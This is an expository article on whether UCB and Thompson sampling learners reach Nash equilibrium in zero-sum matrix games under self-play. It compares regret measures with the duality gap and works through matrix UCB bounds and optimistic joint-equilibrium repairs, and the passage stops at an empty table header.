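# UCB and Thompson sampling in self-play on matrix games: when the learners reach Nash equilibrium and when they do not

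## The repeated matrix game, the two learning rules, and how distance from equilibrium is measured

Upper confidence bounds (UCB) and Thompson sampling are two rules for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Both come from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, each of which pays out at random around its own fixed average. The gambler wants to earn as much as possible while still finding out which arm is best. Both rules solve this problem well. In self-play, two learners using the same rule play a game against each other. Neither knows the payoffs at the start, and what an action earns depends on the other learner's choices, which change as it learns. The question is whether the two reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone.

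*Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) gives an example from computer security. An attacker tries to get into a system, a defender tries to prevent it, and at first neither knows the probability of detection for each pair of actions.

### The game and its equilibrium

A two-player zero-sum matrix game is a table $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The row player picks a row $i$ while the column player picks a column $j$. The row player then receives $A_{ij}$ and the column player loses the same amount, so the row player wants the payoff large and the column player wants it small. In rock-paper-scissors, with the actions in that order, a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the table is

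$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&1\\1&0&-1\\-1&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A player who always picks rock loses to anyone who notices. Players therefore randomise. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action: $x$ for the row player, $y$ for the column player. The expected payoff to the row player is $x^\top A y$, the average of the table's cells weighted by how often the two strategies hit them. A pair $(x^\star,y^\star)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

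$$x^\top A y^\star \;\le\; x^{\star\top} A y^\star \;\le\; x^{\star\top} A y \qquad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

The left inequality means that the row player cannot raise its payoff by changing strategy alone, and the right inequality means that the column player cannot lower the row player's payoff by changing strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has one equilibrium, in which both players choose each action with probability 1/3.

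John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every such game the most the row player can guarantee equals the least to which the column player can hold the row player:

$$V=\max_x\min_y x^\top A y=\min_y\max_x x^\top A y .$$

This number is the value of the game. For rock-paper-scissors it is 0. A player therefore gains nothing from knowing an opponent's strategy in advance if that strategy is optimal, which O'Donoghue and colleagues find surprising. Against the uniform mixture, for example, rock, paper and scissors all earn 0.

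The support of a strategy is the set of actions it plays with positive probability. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium support contains all three actions, so the equilibrium is fully mixed. In a pure equilibrium, each player plays a single action. The game with rows $(1,2)$ and $(0,3)$ has a pure equilibrium in its top-left cell, because moving down would lower the row player's payoff by 1 and moving right would lower the column player's payoff by 1. In this second game, a learner only has to find the right action, whereas in rock-paper-scissors it also has to get the probabilities right, and small errors in the estimated payoffs change those probabilities.

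### What the players observe

The players do not know $A$. In each round $t$ they choose strategies $x_t$ and $y_t$, draw actions $I_t$ and $J_t$ from them independently, and observe

$$Y_t=A_{I_tJ_t}+\xi_t ,$$

where $\xi_t$ is random noise with mean zero. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, take the noise to be Gaussian with a known variance $\sigma^2$. The players learn nothing about the cells they did not play. This is bandit feedback, as opposed to full information, where a noisy version of the entire table arrives after each round.

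The setups also differ in whether a player sees the opponent's action. O'Donoghue and colleagues let both players see both actions, so each knows which cell the payoff came from. In *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, by Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), each player sees only their own noisy payoff and need not know that an opponent exists. If a player chooses rock against paper and receives about −1, they learn about the cell (rock, paper) in the first setting, but only that rock went badly that time in the second.

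### UCB and Thompson sampling for a single player

An ordinary bandit is the special case in which the opponent has one action. Arm $i$ has a fixed mean payoff $\mu_i$, the best arm has mean $\mu^\star$, and $\Delta_i=\mu^\star-\mu_i$ is the expected payoff lost by playing arm $i$ once. Regret is the sum of these losses over all rounds.

The standard UCB rule is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) introduced in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* for payoffs between 0 and 1. The learner plays every arm once. After that, in round $t$, it computes for each arm the index

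$$U_i(t)=\hat\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average payoff of arm $i$ so far and $n_i$ the number of times the learner has played it. It then plays the arm with the largest index. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty: large for an arm with few plays, smaller as plays accumulate. Its size is such that the index lies above the arm's true mean with high probability, hence "upper confidence bound". The constant varies a little from text to text; the lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) use $\sqrt{3\ln t/2n_i}$.

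The proof that UCB1 works is short enough to sketch. For the learner to prefer a bad arm $i$ to the best arm, at least one of three things must be true. The average of the best arm lies below its true mean by more than the bonus, or the average of arm $i$ lies above its true mean by more than the bonus, or the bonus of arm $i$ is still larger than $\Delta_i/2$. For given numbers of plays, each of the two estimation errors has probability at most $t^{-4}$, so together they account for only a constant number of mistakes however long the learner plays. And the bonus falls to $\Delta_i/2$ once the learner has played arm $i$ about $8\ln T/\Delta_i^2$ times, where $T$ is the total number of rounds. Multiplying by the cost $\Delta_i$ of each play gives the theorem: regret is at most

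$$8\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i}$$

plus a constant. With two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the bound allows a little over 1,000 plays of the worse arm in 100,000 rounds. Logarithmic growth is slow growth: going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles $\ln T$. It is also the best that any rule can do in the long run, as Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, gets its exploration from chance. The learner keeps a posterior for each arm, that is, a probability distribution over the arm's possible means given the payoffs so far. In each round it draws one value per arm and plays the arm with the largest draw. With Gaussian noise of known variance and no prior preference for any mean, the draw is

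$$\tilde\mu_i\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\hat\mu_i,\;\frac{\sigma^2}{n_i}\right),$$

a normal variable centred on the average so far, with a spread that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_i}$. What the learner draws is a plausible mean, not a plausible single payoff, a distinction that Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) stress in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* because people often get it wrong.

In an example from the same tutorial, a learner has tried one arm 1,000 times with 600 successes, another 1,000 times with 400 successes, and a third only five times with two successes. A greedy learner, which always plays the arm with the highest estimate, would stay with the first arm and probably never find out whether the third is better. Thompson sampling plays each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best, which is about 0.82, 0 and 0.18 for the three arms. It therefore keeps testing the third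 arm, whose success rate is still uncertain, and almost never plays the second, which is almost certainly worse than the first.

Thompson sampling also has logarithmic regret, for essentially the same reason as UCB1. A learner that overrates an arm plays it, which adds regret but also yields payoffs that move the estimate towards the truth and reduce the uncertainty. An underrated arm also gets played again, because under UCB1 its bonus grows with $\ln t$ while the learner neglects it, and under Thompson sampling its wide posterior eventually produces a high draw. Bad choices in a bandit are therefore self-correcting, and most of what follows depends on whether this still holds in a game.

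The logarithmic bounds become very large when arms are nearly equal, because $\Delta_i$ is in the denominator. Bounds that hold for all bandits at once grow like $\sqrt T$ instead. In *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Agrawal and Goyal (2013) proved one of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ for $K$ arms and a Gaussian version of the rule, and showed that no bound of smaller order holds for this version. The two kinds of bound are consistent because the logarithmic ones keep the arms fixed as $T$ grows, while the $\sqrt T$ ones let the hardest arms vary with $T$. Results about games come in the same two kinds, and a comparison between $\log T$ and $\sqrt T$ is fair only when both results are of the same kind.

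### When the payoffs depend on another learner

Put a second learner on the other side of the table. The expected payoff of the row player's action $i$ in round $t$ is now

$$(Ay_t)_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,y_{t,j},$$

and this moves whenever the opponent's strategy $y_t$ moves. The analysis of UCB1 tolerates a good deal, including dependence between arms, but it does require that the expected payoff of an arm, given everything that came before, stay at $\mu_i$. A learning opponent breaks precisely that condition. Suppose the column player has played rock for a hundred rounds and the row player has answered with paper each time. The average for paper stands at 1. If the column player now switches to scissors, paper earns −1 from that round on, yet its average would take another hundred losses to get back to zero. Russo and colleagues make the general point about Thompson sampling in changing environments: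 when the system moves fast, what the learner has gathered soon loses its relevance.

A second difficulty, separate from the movement, is that the learner does not fully control what it samples. In a bandit it alone chooses the arm, but in a game it chooses the row and the opponent chooses the column. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023) point this out in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, again with rock-paper-scissors. If the column player never plays rock, the row player never receives a payoff from the rock column, whatever it plays. In that game, avoiding rock hurts the column player, because a row player who knows about it can mix rock and scissors with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 and win 1/3 per round on average. In other games the opponent can avoid a column without lowering its own payoff. A learner can then hold a wrong belief about a cell, earn less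 because of it, and receive no observation that would correct it, so self-correction is not automatic as it is in a bandit.

Learners respond to this in two very different ways, according to what they keep track of.

A matrix learner sees both actions and keeps an average and a count for each of the $mn$ cells. The quantities it estimates stay fixed, since the mean of cell $(i,j)$ is $A_{ij}$ no matter how often or why the opponent plays column $j$. The learner builds a complete table from its estimates and plays an equilibrium strategy of that table. Matrix UCB adds a confidence bonus to every cell before computing the equilibrium, while Nash-TS draws the table at random from the posterior, and both players use the same draw. A matrix learner can still lack data on some cells, because the opponent's actions partly determine which cells it observes.

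A naive learner tracks the average payoff of each of its own $m$ actions and runs UCB1 or Thompson sampling on them as if the opponent were part of the environment. The name comes from O'Donoghue and colleagues, who included "naive" versions of both rules in their comparisons. A naive learner needs less information and memory and does not compute an equilibrium, but the mean payoff it estimates for each action has no fixed value in self-play.

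*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) describes Exp3, a third algorithm that comparisons often include. Exp3 gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the action's estimated total payoff, and draws an action at random in proportion to the weights, with some uniform exploration mixed in. It divides each payoff by the probability of the action that earned it, so that the estimates for rarely played actions are unbiased. Its regret against the best single action stays low for any sequence of payoffs, including one an adversary picks. Exp3 works from the same observations as a naive learner but does not assume that actions have fixed mean payoffs.

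### Four measures, and how they disagree

"Regret" has several meanings in this literature, and two papers can report opposite verdicts on the same play because they measure different things.

Nash regret compares the row player's earnings with the value of the game:

$$R^{\text{Nash}}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\left(V-x_t^\top A y_t\right).$$

The benchmark is fixed, and a player who plays the equilibrium strategy never has positive expected Nash regret. Nash regret can be negative against a weak opponent, because the player may earn more than $V$.

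In self-play that sign is a nuisance. Whatever the row player gains over $V$ the column player loses, so wins and losses in different rounds cancel and a total near zero says little. For this reason O'Donoghue and colleagues report absolute Nash regret in their experiments:

$$R^{\text{abs}}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\left|V-x_t^\top A y_t\right| .$$

They describe it as a loose measure of how far the players are from equilibrium. A best-response opponent knows both $A$ and the learner's current strategy, and picks the reply that minimizes the learner's expected payoff. Against this opponent, that payoff never exceeds $V$, so the two versions are equal.

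External regret replaces the value of the game with the best single action in hindsight. For the row player and the column player it is

$$R^{\text{row}}_T=\max_i\sum_{t=1}^T (Ay_t)_i-\sum_{t=1}^T x_t^\top A y_t,\qquad R^{\text{col}}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T x_t^\top A y_t-\min_j\sum_{t=1}^T (x_t^\top A)_j .$$

External regret is never smaller than Nash regret, because the equilibrium strategy $x^\star$ would have earned at least $V$ in every round, and the best single action earns at least as much in total as any fixed mixture. A low external regret therefore guarantees a low Nash regret, but the converse is false. In an example from O'Donoghue and colleagues, the column player plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in every round. Always playing rock earns 0.4 per round against this opponent, while the uniform equilibrium strategy earns 0. A row player who uses the equilibrium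 strategy therefore has zero Nash regret, but their external regret grows by 0.4 every round.

Whether external regret or Nash regret is the better standard depends on the learner's goal. A learner can lower its external regret by exploiting a weak opponent. Maiti and colleagues argue that external regret misrepresents the incentives of two self-interested players. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can drive the row player's external regret up to order $\sqrt T$, but only by losing an amount that grows in proportion to $T$, which an opponent who cared about payoffs would never do. This is a good argument for using Nash regret when the players are rivals. It is weaker when the aim is to find an equilibrium, because external regret is also useful for that, as shown below.

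None of these quantities looks directly at whether the current pair of strategies is an equilibrium. The duality gap does:

$$\operatorname{Gap}(x,y)=\max_i\,(Ay)_i-\min_j\,(x^\top A)_j .$$

The first term is the row player's payoff from a best response to $y$, and the second is the row player's payoff when the column player best-responds to $x$. The actual payoff $x^\top Ay$ lies between them, so the gap is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. The gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

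Suppose both players always play rock. Every round is a tie and pays 0, which is the value of the game, so Nash regret and absolute Nash regret both stay at zero. But this is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to paper and win 1 every round. The duality gap is $1-(-1)=2$, the largest possible in this game. External regret does grow. After $T$ rounds the row player's is $T$, because always playing paper would have earned $T$ instead of 0. A flat curve of absolute Nash regret is therefore consistent with equilibrium play but does not establish it.

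The table compares this case with a few others in rock-paper-scissors over $T$ rounds, where $T$ is a multiple of three. The "weak mixture" is the opponent that plays the three actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

| Row player / column player | Nash regret (row) | Absolute Nash regret | External regret (row) | Gap of the average strategies | Gap in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock / always rock | 0 | 0 | $T$ | 2 | 2 |
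| Uniform / weak mixture | 0 | 0 | $0.4T$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always rock / weak mixture | $-0.4T$ | $0.4T$ | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Both cycle rock, paper, scissors in step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Uniform / uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth line is the strangest. Two players who move through the three actions in step tie every round, and neither could have done better with any single action. All the regrets are zero. In every single round, though, each player is wide open to a best response. What is at equilibrium here is the average strategy, the mean of all strategies so far,

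$$\bar x_T=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T x_t,\qquad \bar y_T=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T y_t,$$

which is uniform for both players. The current strategy, the one a player uses in the present round (the literature calls it the "last iterate"), never gets anywhere near it.

### Low external regret brings the averages to equilibrium

That the averages in the fourth line come out right is no accident. In a zero-sum game, low external regret for both players always has this effect. Write out the duality gap of the average strategies, then add and subtract the total payoff:

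$$\begin{aligned}
\operatorname{Gap}(\bar x_T,\bar y_T)&=\max_i\,(A\bar y_T)_i-\min_j\,(\bar x_T^\top A)_j\\
&=\frac1T\Big[\max_i\sum_t (Ay_t)_i-\sum_t x_t^\top Ay_t\Big]+\frac1T\Big[\sum_t x_t^\top Ay_t-\min_j\sum_t (x_t^\top A)_j\Big]\\
&=\frac{R^{\text{row}}_T+R^{\text{col}}_T}{T}.
\end{aligned}$$

The middle step uses the zero-sum structure. The row player's earnings are the column player's losses, so the same sum appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels. If both external regrets grow more slowly than $T$, the right-hand side goes to zero and the average strategies approach equilibrium. For learners that randomise based on noisy data, Ito and colleagues state the identity with expected regret on the right and the gap of the expected average strategies on the left.

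Exp3 meets the condition. If the player knows $T$ in advance and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, its expected external regret is at most $2.63\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, where $K$ is the number of its own actions. In rock-paper-scissors without noise, where $K=3$ and payoffs span a range of 2, the bound is about $9.5\sqrt T$ for each player, so the gap of the averages is at most about $19/\sqrt T$. This guarantee falls below 0.1 after about 36,000 rounds. In general, Exp3's rate is of order $\sqrt{(m+n)/T}$ up to logarithmic factors, and Ito and colleagues note that no algorithm improves on it in the worst case.

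The theorem does not yet give a guarantee for UCB1 or Thompson sampling, because their regret bounds assume arms with fixed means, and a naive learner in self-play has no such arms. Applying the identity to two naive learners first requires a bound on their external regret against each other.

The theorem is also silent about current strategies. When two copies of Exp3 played rock-paper-scissors in the experiments of O'Donoghue and colleagues, their strategies circled the equilibrium together, now one ahead and now the other, and absolute Nash regret grew linearly. The averages can converge while this goes on. Abe and colleagues therefore use a stricter yardstick, the cumulative duality gap

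$$\sum_{t=1}^T\operatorname{Gap}(x_t,y_t),$$

which charges the players in every round for the distance of their current strategies from equilibrium. Because the gap is a convex function of the two strategies together, the gap of the averages is never larger than the average of the gaps. A cumulative gap that grows more slowly than $T$ thus takes care of the average strategies as well, whereas the cycling players show that good averages are no evidence of a small cumulative gap. If one player has only a single action, the cumulative gap reduces to the other player's ordinary bandit regret, which makes it the natural extension of the quantity for which UCB1 and Thompson sampling have their logarithmic bounds.

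By this measure, naive UCB1 cannot reach equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. Except when actions tie for the highest index, its past payoffs determine its next action, so its current strategy puts probability 1 on a single action. Every pair of single actions in rock-paper-scissors has a duality gap of 2, whether the round is a win, a loss or a tie. A naive Thompson sampler plays each action with the probability that its sample is the highest, so its current strategy could in principle be uniform.

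## UCB on an estimated payoff matrix

Matrix UCB adapts UCB1 to games by adding the bonus to each cell of the payoff matrix, whose mean stays fixed while the opponent learns. Because the opponent chooses the column, good estimates of the cells are not enough to determine how to play, so the learner solves a small game in every round.

### The algorithm

O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with variance 1, and that the learner knows the number of rounds $T$ in advance. Write $N_{ij}$ for the number of visits to cell $(i,j)$ so far and $\hat A_{ij}$ for their average payoff, or 0 if there have been none. Before each round the row player computes an inflated table

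$$U_{ij}=\hat A_{ij}+b_{ij},\qquad b_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2mnT^2)}{\max(1,N_{ij})}},$$

and then plays the strategy that would guarantee the most if $U$ were the true table:

$$x_t\in\arg\max_x\,\min_y\; x^\top U y .$$

It draws an action from $x_t$, sees the opponent's action and the noisy payoff, and updates that one cell.

The learner finds $x_t$ by solving a linear program. It maximises a number $v$ subject to $\sum_i x_iU_{ij}\ge v$ for every column $j$, with the $x_i$ non-negative and summing to 1. Each constraint covers one pure reply by the opponent. Mixed replies need no extra constraints because their payoffs are averages of the pure replies' payoffs. Standard software solves these programs quickly even for large matrices.

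Matrix UCB cannot start by playing every cell once, as UCB1 does with arms, because the opponent may never choose some column. Instead, it gives each empty cell an average of zero and a bonus greater than 1, so the inflated entry is higher than any payoff the cell could have.

The bonuses are large compared with the possible payoffs, which span a range of 1. In a 3×3 game with $T=1{,}000$, the bonus is about $5.8/\sqrt{N_{ij}}$, which falls below 1 only after 34 visits. If the players spread their 1,000 rounds evenly, each cell ends with 111 visits and a bonus of 0.55.

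A bonus on a cell also affects behaviour differently from a bonus on an arm. Take a game in which the row player earns 1 for matching the column player's choice and 0 otherwise:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its value is 1/2, and both players should mix evenly. Suppose that after 975 of 1,000 rounds all four averages happen to be exactly right, with 300 visits to every cell except the bottom-right one, which has 75. The bonuses are 0.33 for the first three cells and 0.65 for the last, so the row player solves

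$$U=\begin{pmatrix}1.33&0.33\\0.33&1.65\end{pmatrix}.$$

The row player's maximin mixture puts probability 0.57 on the top row. The extra bonus makes the row player choose the bottom row less often, whereas in a bandit it would have made the learner choose the less-explored option more often. This happens because a maximin mixture gives the row player the same expected payoff against either column. Since the bottom row now looks so profitable against the right column, the row player can equalise the two payoffs while playing it less often.

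### The bound, against any opponent

The theorem of O'Donoghue and colleagues states that the expected Nash regret of matrix UCB is at most

$$1+2\sqrt{mnT\ln(2mnT^2)},$$

whatever the opponent does. That includes a best-response opponent, which sees $x_t$ but not the action the row player draws from it. The proof has three steps, and the constant needs some care.

The bonus is wide enough that, for a given cell and number of visits, the average misses the true mean by more than the bonus in a given direction (above or below) with probability at most $1/(2mnT^2)$. Summing this bound over both directions, all $mn$ cells and at most $T$ visit counts gives a probability of at most $1/T$ that any average misses by more than its bonus. The regret in that case is at most 1 per round for $T$ rounds, so such failures add at most 1 to the expected regret. From here on, we assume that every average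 is within one bonus of its true mean.

Then every entry of $U$ is at least as large as the corresponding entry of $A$. Raising payoffs cannot lower what the row player can guarantee, so the value of the game with payoff matrix $U$ is at least $V$, which is the optimism step.

Next, the strategy $x_t$ guarantees the value of the inflated game against every reply, and the opponent's actual strategy $y_t$ is one of those replies. Therefore $x_t^\top U y_t\ge V$, and

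$$V-x_t^\top A y_t\;\le\; x_t^\top (U-A)\,y_t\;\le\; 2\,x_t^\top b\,y_t .$$

The right-hand side is twice the expected bonus of the cell the players are about to play. The factor of 2 appears because an inflated entry includes both the bonus and the error in the average, which can be as large as the bonus.

It remains to add up bonuses along the path of play. Write $\ell$ for $\ln(2mnT^2)$. A cell that the players visit $N$ times contributes

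$$\sqrt{2\ell}\left(1+1+\frac1{\sqrt2}+\dots+\frac1{\sqrt{N-1}}\right)\le 2\sqrt{2\ell N}.$$

The visits to all cells sum to $T$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of $\sqrt{N_{ij}}$ over the cells is at most $\sqrt{mnT}$. The expected Nash regret is therefore at most

$$1+4\sqrt{2\,mnT\ln(2mnT^2)} .$$

This is the published rate with a constant $2\sqrt2$ times larger. The published proof assumes that an inflated entry exceeds the true payoff by exactly one bonus, which holds only if the average equals the true payoff. It also bounds the sum in the last step by $\sqrt{4\ell N}$. This bound already fails at three visits, where the bracket equals 2.71 but would have to be at most 2.45. Neither error affects how the regret grows with $m$, $n$ or $T$.

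The constants in the bound matter for short runs. For a 3×3 game and 1,000 rounds, the published formula gives about 776. The learner cannot lose more than 1,000 in that time, so this bound rules out little. The constant that the proof supports gives about 2,190, which is above the maximum possible loss and so rules out nothing. This second bound drops below one unit per round only after about 5,800 rounds, and after a million rounds it still allows an average loss of 0.09 per round. Actual losses are much smaller, as the rock-paper-scissors experiments of O'Donoghue and colleagues show, and the theorem is useful mainly for its growth rate. No algorithm can improve on order $\sqrt T$ in the worst case, because the ordinary bandit is a special case of the game. O'Donoghue and colleagues conjecture that even for a fixed matrix no logarithmic bound holds against all opponents.

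The argument holds however the opponent chooses $y_t$. A cell that the opponent avoids adds nothing to the sum, even if the learner's estimate of it is badly wrong. The opponent can hold the row player below $V$ only by steering play into cells whose inflated entries are too high, and each visit to such a cell shrinks its bonus. Optimism is therefore still self-correcting in a game, at least with respect to the learner's own payoff.

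### Both players use it

In self-play the column player follows the same rule from its own side. Its payoffs are the negatives of the row player's, so adding a bonus to them means subtracting one from $\hat A$. It computes a deflated table and plays

$$L_{ij}=\hat A_{ij}-b_{ij},\qquad y_t\in\arg\min_y\,\max_x\; x^\top L\, y .$$

Both players have seen the same actions and payoffs, so they agree on $\hat A$ and on the bonuses. They nevertheless solve two different games. In the matching example the column player's table is

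$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0.67&-0.33\\-0.33&0.35\end{pmatrix},$$

and its solution is to play left with probability 0.40. The row player's table has a value of 0.90 and the column player's has a value of 0.08, while the true value is 0.5. The pair $(x_t,y_t)$ is not an equilibrium of either table, nor of the table of averages, which in this example is the true one.

What the bound says about such play is the subject of a corollary by Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback*. They study markets in which a platform pairs up agents from two sides and each matched pair plays a zero-sum game. With one agent on each side, the market reduces to ordinary self-play. The proof takes the per-round inequality above and writes it down for both players. The row player's version says that the payoff is not far below $V$, and the column player's version says that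 it is not far above. The right-hand side is the same in both, so

$$\left|V-x_t^\top A y_t\right|\le 2\,x_t^\top b\,y_t .$$

Summing over the rounds gives an absolute Nash regret of order $\sqrt{mnT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The regret grows with the square root of the number of cells, $mn$, as it does for a single learner. The second learner adds no further factor because both use the same counts, so each round reduces the uncertainty for both.

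This improves on the one-sided theorem because gains and losses can no longer cancel. But Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis write that their agents "only converge toward the value of the game", and agents can do that while still being far from an equilibrium.

### Payoffs near the value, strategies far from equilibrium

In the matching example, $x_t=(0.57,0.43)$ and $y_t=(0.40,0.60)$ give an expected payoff of 0.486, only 0.014 from the value, but the duality gap is 0.167, twelve times as much. The column player could hold the row player to 0.43 by always playing right, and the row player could earn 0.60 by always playing the bottom row.

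There is a general reason for this. At a fully mixed equilibrium $(x^\star,y^\star)$, each player's equilibrium strategy yields exactly $V$ against anything the other does, and a line of algebra gives

$$x^\top A y-V=(x-x^\star)^\top A\,(y-y^\star).$$

The payoff error is a product of the two players' errors, while the duality gap is proportional to the errors themselves. If both strategies are off by about a tenth, the payoff is off by about a hundredth. If both errors shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, absolute Nash regret grows roughly like $\ln T$ and the cumulative duality gap grows like $\sqrt T$.

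In the matching example, the strategies would still converge if the players kept visiting every cell. Cells that they don't visit are a more serious problem. The sum in the proof includes bonuses only for the cells they visit, but whether $x_t$ is safe depends on the worst column for it, which the opponent may not be playing.

Consider the game

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&0\\1/2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its value is 1/2. The column player can hold the row player to 1/2 by playing left, and the row player can secure 1/2 by playing the bottom row. Suppose both players know three of the cells exactly and have never played the top-right one, whose bonus is some $b>1$. The two tables are then

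$$U=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&b\\1/2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&-b\\1/2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In $U$ every strategy of the row player guarantees exactly 1/2, so always playing top is an acceptable choice. In $L$ the column player's only optimal strategy is left. Right could be very good for it if the row player plays top, but the maximin calculation uses the row player's best response, which is bottom and gives the row player 1. The players therefore choose top and left. The payoff equals the value, so the regret is zero, and the bonus in the played cell is also zero, so the inequality in the corollary holds. Yet the column player could switch to right and cut the row player's payoff from 1/2 to 0. The duality gap is 1/2, but the players never detect it because they never play the top-right cell.

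This gap in the proof does not establish that the algorithm fails. In an actual run no bonus is exactly zero, and small differences between the bonuses in the left column would break the tie and might lead the players to the missing cell. But the corollary does not show that they reach it, or how soon. Abe and colleagues, who ran matrix UCB on both sides as a baseline for Nash-TS, likewise point out that the guarantee for a single learner does not directly bound the pair's cumulative duality gap.

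### Choosing both strategies together

The repair came from research on zero-sum Markov games, which last $H$ steps. At each step, the players are in one of $S$ states and choose actions simultaneously. The state and actions determine the payoff and the probabilities of the next state. A matrix game is a Markov game with one step and one state.

Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, start from the obvious idea of letting the maximising player act greedily on upper bounds and the minimising player on lower bounds. They object that this is not yet a well-defined algorithm, because what is greedy for one player depends on what the other one does. Matrix UCB settles the matter by having each player prepare for an imaginary worst-case opponent. Bai and Jin instead require each strategy to be a best response to the strategy that the other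 player will actually use. For a single matrix this means finding a pair $(x_t,y_t)$ with

$$x_t^\top U y_t=\max_i\,(Uy_t)_i,\qquad x_t^\top L\,y_t=\min_j\,(x_t^\top L)_j .$$

Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the row player's payoffs are $U$ and the column player's losses are $L$. That game is general-sum, meaning one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. Nash's theorem guarantees that it has an equilibrium.

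The duality gap now follows in two lines. As long as the true table lies between $L$ and $U$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\operatorname{Gap}(x_t,y_t)&=\max_i\,(Ay_t)_i-\min_j\,(x_t^\top A)_j\\
&\le\max_i\,(Uy_t)_i-\min_j\,(x_t^\top L)_j\;=\;x_t^\top(U-L)\,y_t\;=\;2\,x_t^\top b\,y_t .
\end{aligned}$$

The last expression is the same one that bounded the Nash regret. Summing over cells as before, with the bonuses of matrix UCB, shows that the expected cumulative duality gap is at most $1+4\sqrt{2mnT\ln(2mnT^2)}$. The same bound therefore holds for the duality gap, which measures distance from equilibrium. The argument depends on the equality in the second line. The column player actually plays the reply that looks most damaging to $x_t$ under the lower bounds, so if $x_t$ has a weakness that the data have not ruled out, the players collect data there.

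In the last example, the pair (top, left) is no longer admissible, because the lower bounds make right the column player's better choice against top. One admissible pair is (top, right), which plays the missing cell. In all the others, the column player chooses left and the row player plays top with probability at most $1/(2(1+b))$. Those pairs are true equilibria of $A$, so the players don't need to test the missing cell.

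In games with several steps, the bounds must account for more, because the payoff from continuing depends on how both players behave later. Bai and Jin prove that their upper estimate exceeds what a best-responding opponent could obtain against the current strategy, and they prove the corresponding result for the lower estimate. They stress that bounding only the Nash equilibrium value would not be enough. This is again the distinction between payoff guarantees and duality gap, which is harder to handle when games are chained together.

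A small cumulative gap still allows the gap to be large in occasional rounds. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) gives a different kind of algorithm that uses the same observations. When each player has $d$ actions, this algorithm keeps the gap at order $\sqrt{d/t}$ in every round $t$, up to logarithmic factors.

### The price in computation and coordination

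Matrix UCB needs two linear programs per round. Equilibria of general-sum games are much harder to compute. The problem is PPAD-complete, and researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. Bai and Jin note that the classical Lemke–Howson algorithm is usually fast in practice. They also give a version with guaranteed polynomial running time, which explores first and then commits to an equilibrium of the estimated game, but its regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$.

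Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, avoid the difficult computation by asking for less. Their algorithm looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium of the game with tables $U$ and $L$. This is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over pairs of actions such that neither player would gain by ignoring it and committing in advance to one fixed action. The conditions are linear in $\sigma$, so a polynomial-time computation suffices. The weaker concept still supports the argument. Let $x$ and $y$ be the separate distributions of the two players' actions under $\sigma$. Then

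$$\mathbb E_\sigma[U_{ij}]\ge\max_i\,(Uy)_i\ge\max_i\,(Ay)_i,\qquad \mathbb E_\sigma[L_{ij}]\le\min_j\,(x^\top L)_j\le\min_j\,(x^\top A)_j,$$

and subtracting gives $\operatorname{Gap}(x,y)\le 2\,\mathbb E_\sigma[b_{ij}]$.

However, the expectation on the right is over $\sigma$, so the bonuses shrink accordingly only if the players draw their pair of actions jointly from $\sigma$. Two separate players with the same data could each compute the same Nash equilibrium of $(U,L)$, given a fixed rule for choosing among several, and then randomise independently. For a correlated equilibrium, they also need a shared random draw. This is easy to arrange when one program controls both sides, the setting Xie and colleagues intend for this version, but would be an obstacle for two actual rivals.

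In *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020) also compute a joint policy for both players from optimistic estimates, and reduce the data needed. The table gives the number of plays that suffices for a duality gap of at most $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of actions the two players have in each state.

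| Method | Markov game | Single matrix | Polynomial running time |
|---|---|---|---|
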